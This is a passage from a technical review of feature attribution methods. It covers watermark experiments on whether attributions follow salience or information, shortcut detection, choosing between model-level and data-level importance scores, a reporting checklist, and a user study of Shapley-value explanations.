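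Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradients for one image also highlight places where the digit appears in other images. A simplified version of their data shows how it happens. Each case has ten features. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and all the others are 0. The model $f(x) = x_1 + \dots + x_5$ always predicts the class correctly, but its gradient is 1 for each of the first five features in every case, so it can't show which of them holds the signal. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have the same fault.

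The gradient still describes $f$ correctly, since raising any of the first five features would raise the output, but it does not explain what produced the output in this case. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value would assign all the attribution to the right feature here, though Yang and Kim had warned about this step.

### A watermark that is informative, uninformative or new

Yang and Kim compared attributions for the same object between networks that could use it to predict the label and networks that could not. *Feature salience*, by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, makes a similar comparison with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, and adds networks that never saw the planted mark in training. They made three versions of the data by adding a pale, translucent watermark near the top of some photographs:

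- In the informative version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark.
- In the uninformative version, half of each had it.
- In the third version, no photograph had it.

They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested each network on all three. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

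| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the first group of networks had learned to use the watermark. They didn't rely on it completely, because the animals were still visible and predicted the label better than the watermark, which alone would give an AUROC of 0.80.

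Clark, Oliveira and colleagues then took test photographs with and without the watermark and applied five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP (ε and αβ), deconvolution, which passes signals backwards through the network, and Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values from gradients. They ignored the signs of the scores and calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

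$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance of a pixel in the watermark area}}{\text{average importance of a pixel in the whole image}}.$$

A value of 2 means that pixels in this area got twice the average importance. The researchers considered four main explanations for a high value, each with its own prediction:

- If attributions follow information about the label, RIW should be highest for networks trained with the informative watermark. It should be high even in photographs without the watermark, since its absence suggests a cat.
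- If they follow suppression, RIW should also be high for networks trained with the uninformative watermark, which may have learned to subtract it from the animal underneath.
- If they follow novelty, RIW should be high only for networks that never saw the watermark in training.
- If they follow salience, meaning how much something stands out in the image, RIW should be high whenever the watermark is visible, whatever the training.

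The results fit salience best. This table gives the average RIW for cats and dogs together:

| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training | Range without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 | 1.05–1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 | 1.04–1.19 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 | 1.04–1.18 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 | 1.07–1.20 |
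| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 | 0.98–1.14 |

A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, scored 1.69 with the watermark and 1.06 without it. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in RIW. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3 per cent. The results were similar when the watermark appeared in random positions.

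The 3 per cent figure understates the effect of training because it comes from pooling photographs with and without the watermark, and the large gap between those two groups adds to the total variation. The published means and standard errors imply that, among watermarked photographs alone, the difference between informative and uninformative training explains roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the variation. That is still too little to be useful for a single photograph. With Integrated Gradients, a random photograph explained through an "informative" network would have a higher RIW than one explained through an "uninformative" network only about 70 per cent of the time.

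### The same pictures with the colours coded backwards

To find out which kind of salience mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with the colour coding reversed, so that 0 meant brightest and 1 meant darkest. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained on images with the watermark, and showed no clear shift for the others. Deconvolution, LRP-αβ and the edge detector still gave the area more importance.

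The baseline explains much of this reversal. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline, which was 0 here. If a bright pixel has the value 0.9 and the network's output changes in proportion to it, with weight $w$, the pixel's score is $0.9w$. With reversed coding, the same pixel has the value 0.1 and the equivalent network has weight $-w$, so the score is $-0.1w$. Its magnitude is nine times smaller, although the picture and the prediction are the same. With a baseline of 0, the method compares the picture with a black image under the first coding and with a white image under the second.

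A second study changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. In the informative version, the researchers darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. In the uninformative version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Lightness affected the networks more than the watermark did. For networks trained on the informative version, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness stopped predicting the class.

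The researchers then measured how much importance the methods gave to the lightness values, compared with hue and saturation. Darkening was as informative as lightening, so a method that followed information would have given lightness more importance in both cases. Instead, four of the methods gave it more importance in lightened photographs and less in darkened ones, however the network was trained. Deconvolution, by contrast, gave lightness slightly more importance in both, but only for networks trained on the informative version, as a method that followed information would.

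### Were the attributions wrong about the networks?

These studies are strong evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't necessarily predict the label. It is less clear that the attributions misdescribed the networks. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues write that attributions are dominated by the test image, "largely independent of the actual model". But for the same watermarked photographs, the average RIW from LRP-αβ ranged from 1.70 to 3.03 depending on how they had trained the network, while the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, gave the same result each time.

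The highest scores came from networks trained without the watermark. Their AUROC still fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when the watermark appeared at random, and to 0.85 when it appeared mostly on dogs, so a method that explains their outputs should give it some importance. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark may also have used it as a suppressor. The analysis relates attributions to the kind of training, not to how much the watermark changed each network's output. Comparing each network's outputs for the same photograph with and without the watermark would separate faithful attributions from mistaken ones.

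Ignoring the signs of the scores may also have hidden a difference between the networks. If half the watermark's pixels score +1 and half score −1, their total contribution is zero, but without the signs they look as important as pixels that all score +1. Networks trained with the informative watermark should treat it as evidence for "dog", so adding up the signed scores might separate them from the others. The researchers ignored the signs because they wanted a measure of importance that did not depend on the class. Ignoring them also matches how people read a heat map that shows only the strength of the scores.

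Both studies used the methods' default settings, including a zero reference for Gradient SHAP. A better reference for this question would be the same photograph without the watermark. Integrated Gradients would then give a score of zero to every pixel outside the watermark, and the scores inside it would add up to the watermark's effect on the output. This only works for a mark the analyst already knows about, so it can't be used to search for unknown shortcuts.

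The two studies also tested only one type of network, a fairly small convolutional one, and left out LIME, Grad-CAM and plain gradients. In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues had already found that explanations resembled the output of edge detectors with three types of model, but the explanations also differed between those types. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over to other models, such as the transformers now common in image recognition. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026.

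Some earlier successes are in doubt because the planted features were conspicuous. SHAP did best on large, visible watermarks in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but so would a method that just highlighted conspicuous things. However, the share of attribution that SHAP gave to watermarks also rose during training as the networks became more accurate. The watermarks didn't become more conspicuous during training, so at least some of that increase must have come from changes in the networks. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues point out that artificial lesions in medical benchmarks may also be too easy to highlight, and call for planted features that blend into the background.

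### Finding shortcuts that nobody planted

In practice, analysts look for shortcuts, features such as watermarks that predict the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A heat map of one test image can't show a shortcut that isn't in that image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a patch planted so that a network would use it to recognise sheep. When the network misclassified an image without the patch, a Grad-CAM map of that image could not reveal the patch. Tracing the prediction back to the training images and mapping the important pixels there showed that the network relied largely on the patch.

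*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance across the whole data set, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ among three models. This could help control for salience, because a feature that stands out equally for all three models would raise the same blocks in each ranking. A difference between the rankings would still need checking, since the watermark received the most importance in networks trained without it.

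*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds such a check. It groups attribution maps to find patterns that recur across images, then masks parts of the input or suppresses the suspected shortcut inside the trained network. If the model's performance changes, the region that stands out on the map also affects the model.

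## Choosing a method when the goal is not settled

People often choose an attribution method before deciding what they want to know. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners from industry and science to choose between explanation methods and give their reasons. According to Ewald and colleagues, most chose on superficial grounds, such as when a method was published or whether its output matched their intuition. Krishna and colleagues also found that methods disagree, so the choice matters. Sarpong and Commey report that, across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

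### Start with the decision

One way to tell whether a question is about the model or the data is to imagine replacing the model with another that is equally accurate. If the answer should stay the same, the question is about the data. A geneticist looking for genes related to a disease, for example, would want the same answer from both models. A borrower who was refused a loan is asking about the model that refused her, so scores for its replacement are no use to her.

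The table lists five common decisions and the quantities relevant to each. The quantities listed for dropping a measurement, screening and sharing credit are the ones Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend.

| Decision | Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a refused loan | The model's response to this applicant's details | Interventional Shapley values with a stated reference applicant, or direct queries |
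| Debugging a model | The model's reliance on a suspect feature | Change the feature in failing cases and run the model again |
| Dropping a costly measurement | Unique importance | Refit the model without it |
| Screening for candidate genes | Stand-alone importance | Test each gene separately against the outcome |
| Sharing credit among correlated measurements | Shapley importance | Observational SAGE |

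Some of these decisions can involve both questions. A borrower may complain that the bank counted her postcode against her, and also that her postcode has nothing to do with whether she will repay. Shapley values for the bank's model can support the first complaint, which is about the model, but not the second, which is about borrowers.

Unique importance is the right quantity for deciding whether to drop a measurement if the model can be retrained, and model reliance is the right one if it can't. In the opening example, a clinic that stops measuring $X_1$ loses little accuracy if it can retrain the model on the noisy copy, but loses all of it if it bought a fixed model that uses only $X_1$.

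When debugging, neither a feature's score for the model nor its score for the data shows whether the feature will be available when a prediction is needed. Suppose a hospital's table includes a billing code that staff enter only after a diagnosis. The code will score high for both the model and the data because it does predict the diagnosis, but it won't exist yet when a doctor needs the prediction. To find this out, someone has to ask when staff record each column.

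### Two scores for an undecided analyst

If the decision is still open, the analyst can compute one score for the model and one for the data:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on data it did not see in training, and compare it with a different kind of learner. If the other learner predicts clearly better, this model has missed something, and its low scores are weak evidence about the data.
2. Try to predict each feature from all the others. This finds overlap that pairwise correlations can miss, such as a column that is the sum of ten others.
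3. Compute permutation importance on the unseen data as the score for the model.
4. Compute stand-alone importance as the score for the data, using a statistical test or a new model fitted to each feature alone. Don't derive it from the original model, because two scores from one model share its mistakes.
5. Where the two scores disagree about a feature, run a further test on that feature.

An analyst who expects to be dropping measurements should use unique importance in step 4 instead.

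For example, suppose the severity of a disease is $Y = S + \varepsilon$, where $S$ is a patient's true hormone level, with variance 1, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The data contain four features:

- $X_1 = S + D$ is a laboratory reading of the hormone, where $D$ is instrument drift with variance 0.25. Because the hormone drives the disease, this reading is the driver.
- $X_2 = S + U$ is a symptom score, where $U$ has variance 1. It is a proxy.
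- $X_3 = D$ is the drift, which the laboratory measures on a blank sample. It is a suppressor.
- $X_4$ is an exact copy of $X_1$.

All the quantities are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The fitted model is $f(X) = X_1 - X_3$, which recovers $S$ exactly and is therefore the best possible predictor. It does not use the symptom score or the duplicate.

| Feature | Permutation importance | Stand-alone importance | What the pattern suggests | Test that would decide, and its result |
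|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (driver) | 2.5 | 0.8 | The model uses it, and it predicts the target | Refit without it and its duplicate: error rises by 0.5 |
| $X_2$ (proxy) | 0 | 0.5 | It predicts the target, but the model gets that information elsewhere | Refit with $X_2$ and $X_3$ only: error rises by 0.5, so it can't fully replace the reading |
| $X_3$ (suppressor) | 0.5 | 0 | It helps only in combination, or the model uses it by accident | Refit without it: error rises by 0.17, so the use is no accident |
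| $X_4$ (duplicate) | 0 | 0.8 | Same as for the proxy | Refit with $X_4$ and $X_3$ only: error stays the same, so it can fully replace the reading |

The proxy and the duplicate both have a score of zero for the model and a positive score for the data. Their correlations with $X_1$ (0.63 for the proxy and 1 for the duplicate) suggest the difference between them, and the refits confirm it.

The suppressor's pattern has three common explanations. The feature may remove noise from another, as $X_3$ does. It may interact with another, like a coin in the exclusive-or example. Or the model may have given opposite weights to two near-copies of an irrelevant feature, as in Ewald and colleagues' simulation. The analyst can rule out the last explanation if refitting the model without the feature raises the error. To separate the other two, the analyst can fit a model that only adds up the features'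 separate effects. $X_3$ improves such a model, but the coin doesn't.

An analyst who relied on unique importance alone would be badly misled here and would keep only the blank sample. Because of the duplicate, unique importance is 0.17 for the blank sample, which is the suppressor, and zero for the other three features. It is safer to treat close copies as a group and remove them together. None of these tests shows that the hormone causes the disease.

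Real models rarely give scores of exactly zero. Burk and colleagues simulated a target equal to $2X_1 + X_3$ plus a little noise, with a feature $X_2$ that isn't in the formula but has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. A random forest gave $X_3$ a permutation importance of 1.82 and $X_2$ only 0.15. But the formula implies that $X_2$ alone explains 51 per cent of the target's variance, while $X_3$ alone explains 20 per cent. An auditor of this forest should therefore rank $X_3$ well above $X_2$, but a researcher who can't measure $X_1$ and can measure only one other feature should choose $X_2$.

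### What agreement and disagreement mean

If a direct test shows that a feature is associated with the target, that result stands whatever the model's score is. Agreement between the scores matters when the analyst wants to make the stronger claim that the model's ranking of the features is also their ranking in the population.

There is one situation in which this must be true. Suppose the features are independent, their effects add up, and the model is the best possible predictor under squared loss. If $f_j$ is the part of the model that depends on feature $j$, then

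$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = 2\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f_j(X_j)\bigr) = 2\,v(\{j\}).$$

The feature's unique importance is also $\mathrm{Var}(f_j(X_j))$, so all three rankings are the same. The further the data and model are from these conditions, the less an analyst should conclude from agreement between the rankings. It also helps to check whether the ranking holds across other equally accurate models.

Agreement on zero is weaker evidence, because a linear model and stand-alone importance can both miss features that matter only in combination.

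Disagreement between attribution methods can have a technical cause, which is worth ruling out first. In Sarpong and Commey's proposed protocol for comparing two methods, the analyst checks that both explain the same output and define features in the same way, then compares their baselines and how they fill in missing features, and then measures each method's approximation error against a longer run. The analyst should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match.

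By that standard, permutation importance and stand-alone importance can never disagree substantively, because they measure different things. The gap between them is therefore informative, provided that approximation error is not the cause.

### Published advice and where it conflicts

Ewald and colleagues suggest that an analyst may not need importance scores, because direct tests of independence can address the same questions about the data. These tests seem particularly suitable for stand-alone association, which involves only two variables. The options include mutual information and kernel-based tests, which can detect curved relationships. Ewald and colleagues consider interventional SAGE, among other methods, arguably too complex and computationally demanding for assessing stand-alone association. For association given all the other features, they say it is unclear whether CFI, LOCO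 or SAGE is preferable in practice.

This advice is sound for screening, but a test of independence gives only a yes-or-no result. With enough patients, the test will detect even a gene that explains a thousandth of the variance. Someone deciding whether to pay for a measurement also needs to know how much it improves prediction.

Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP, a fast exact method for tree models, as the default for tabular data, and would also discuss observational values when the correlations are structural and meaningful. That default suits questions about the model, but in the hormone example it would give zero to the symptom score and the duplicate. Sarpong and Commey also warn against using any standard attribution method, without strong extra assumptions, to claim that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

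Researchers also disagree about which model to analyse when the question is about the data. Ewald and colleagues understand why Burk and colleagues would approximate the best possible predictor by searching over or combining many models, but they worry that such models are extremely complex, with almost unrestricted interactions, and that too little research has examined how importance methods behave on them. The hormone example suggests an easy precaution, which is to check whether a much simpler model predicts equally well.

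The analyst can also test the whole procedure on data that resemble their own by keeping the real features, with all their correlations, and replacing the target with one generated from a known formula. Chen and colleagues did this with leukaemia patients' genes. If the method can't find the features in the formula, it probably won't find the ones that predict the real target either. Ewald and colleagues call for more benchmarks of this general kind, but caution that simulations lack the complexity of real data and that even the "true" importance of a feature in a simulation can be debatable.

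The simplest simulation, a method called PIMP, requires no formula. The analyst shuffles the target, retrains the model and records the permutation importance of every feature, then repeats this many times. Shuffling preserves the correlations between the features but removes their relationship with the target, so the results show how large a score can get by chance. PIMP does not show whether a high-scoring feature is a driver or a suppressor.

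### A checklist for reporting attributions

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions for single cases. They group the items under three headings:

- **The question:** the model, its training data and the output to be explained; what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display; and the baseline.
- **The method:** how it fills in missing features; the path it follows or the way it samples sets of features; which formal properties it has and lacks; and its approximations, random seeds and uncertainty.
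- **The evidence:** the result of a sanity check, such as whether the scores change when someone randomises the model's weights; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; and the known failures that may apply.

A study that followed the checklist would be much easier to reproduce. Readers could see, for instance, that a zero score came from an interventional method and so does not rule out an association with the target.

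But no item requires authors to state whether their claims are about the model or the data, or how accurate the model is. The item on faithfulness also mixes the two questions by accepting either the deletion test, which is about the model, or ROAR, which is about the data. Authors who want to make claims about the data should also report the model's accuracy, the correlations between features, and a score that does not depend on the model.

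### How analysts judged eight Shapley variants

None of this advice covers what people do with the scores. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The participants completed 3,735 case reviews using data on maternal health, income, card fraud and two kinds of credit.

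For each case, a participant saw the risk score from a logistic regression or a boosted-tree model. Most cases also had an explanation, which consisted of a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences based on them. The participant decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing. The type of Shapley value varied at random among eight variants, but the layout stayed the same.

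The variants differed in how they filled in missing features. They included interventional and observational versions, fixed baselines of zero or the mean, and a "joint-marginal" version that draws each missing feature separately and so breaks every correlation. The table shows odds ratios for five of the eight variants, with standard errors in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation for accuracy and confidence, while for clarity it means average.

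| Variant | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.76 (0.14) | 1.11 (0.14) | 1.18 (0.14) |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 (0.23) | 1.20 (0.16) | 1.52 (0.19) |
| Observational | 0.99 (0.19) | 1.58 (0.20) | 1.23 (0.14) |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 (0.21) | 1.49 (0.19) | 1.17 (0.14) |
| Zero baseline | 1.04 (0.20) | 1.20 (0.15) | 0.57 (0.06) |

No variant reliably improved participants' accuracy, but several made them more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without deciding any better. They advise designers to prefer the interventional, joint-marginal and observational variants for clarity, but to be wary of the observational one because it raises confidence. The study therefore doesn't identify a single best variant.

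They also call the rise in confidence consistent, which is too strong, because the increase for interventional values is smaller than its standard error. The accuracy results are imprecise too. For the joint-marginal variant, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement. The study included only five professionals, so it can't show much about experts.

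The researchers also checked whether computed measures of explanation quality, such as the deletion test, predicted the participants' ratings. None was associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to understand.

Participants in the study were not asked whether they took the scores as facts about the model or about the cases. But the results show that clarity and confidence are poor grounds for choosing a method, because neither was associated with better decisions.

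### The costs of computing both

Computing two scores takes more time, and the extra time depends on the data score. Permutation importance needs only one fitted model. For the 12 features in the bike-sharing data, LOCO needs 13 models, or 195 if the analyst uses 15 random splits to measure uncertainty. SAGE needs no refitting, but the algorithm in Burk and colleagues' software computes predictions for 1,201 sets of features when it uses 100 random feature orders. With 1,000 genes, the number rises to 100,001. Single-feature tests are much faster, which is another reason to begin with them.

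Using two scores also doubles the number of tests that could raise a false alarm. If no feature matters and the tests are independent, 12 tests at the 5 per cent level have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and 24 tests have a 71 per cent chance. Analysts should therefore correct for all the tests they ran, not just those they report. Burk and colleagues point out that the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure controls the false discovery rate however the tests depend on one another, so it is suitable for correlated features.

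Such corrections don't help if a test is for the wrong hypothesis. On their four simulated features, Burk and colleagues ran LOCO with a random forest and a strict Bonferroni correction. The $p$-value was about $2 \times 10^{-33}$ for $X_4$, which is irrelevant, and about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ for $X_2$, which adds nothing once $X_1$ is known. Both features had tiny importance scores, 0.004 and 0.002, compared with 0.75 for $X_1$.

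The forest's default settings are a likely cause. At each split, this software searches a random subset of the features, and the size of the subset is the square root of the number of features, rounded down. It searches two features when there are four but only one when there are three, so removing any column, even pure noise, makes the forest worse. The test correctly detected a difference between two forests, but that difference isn't evidence about the target. A test that kept one forest and swapped in artificial values for each feature gave $p$-values of 0.11 for $X_2$ and 0.40 for $X_4$.

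The drawback that is hardest to measure is the temptation to report whichever score is more convenient. A company facing a fairness review could report that the interventional score for sex is zero and leave out an observational score that isn't. A researcher could report the observational score for a favourite gene and leave out the interventional score of zero, which would show that the model ignored the gene. The practitioners who chose methods by intuition would probably do this without noticing. The best protection is to write down, before computing anything, which decision each score will inform and what result would change that decision, and then publish both scores.
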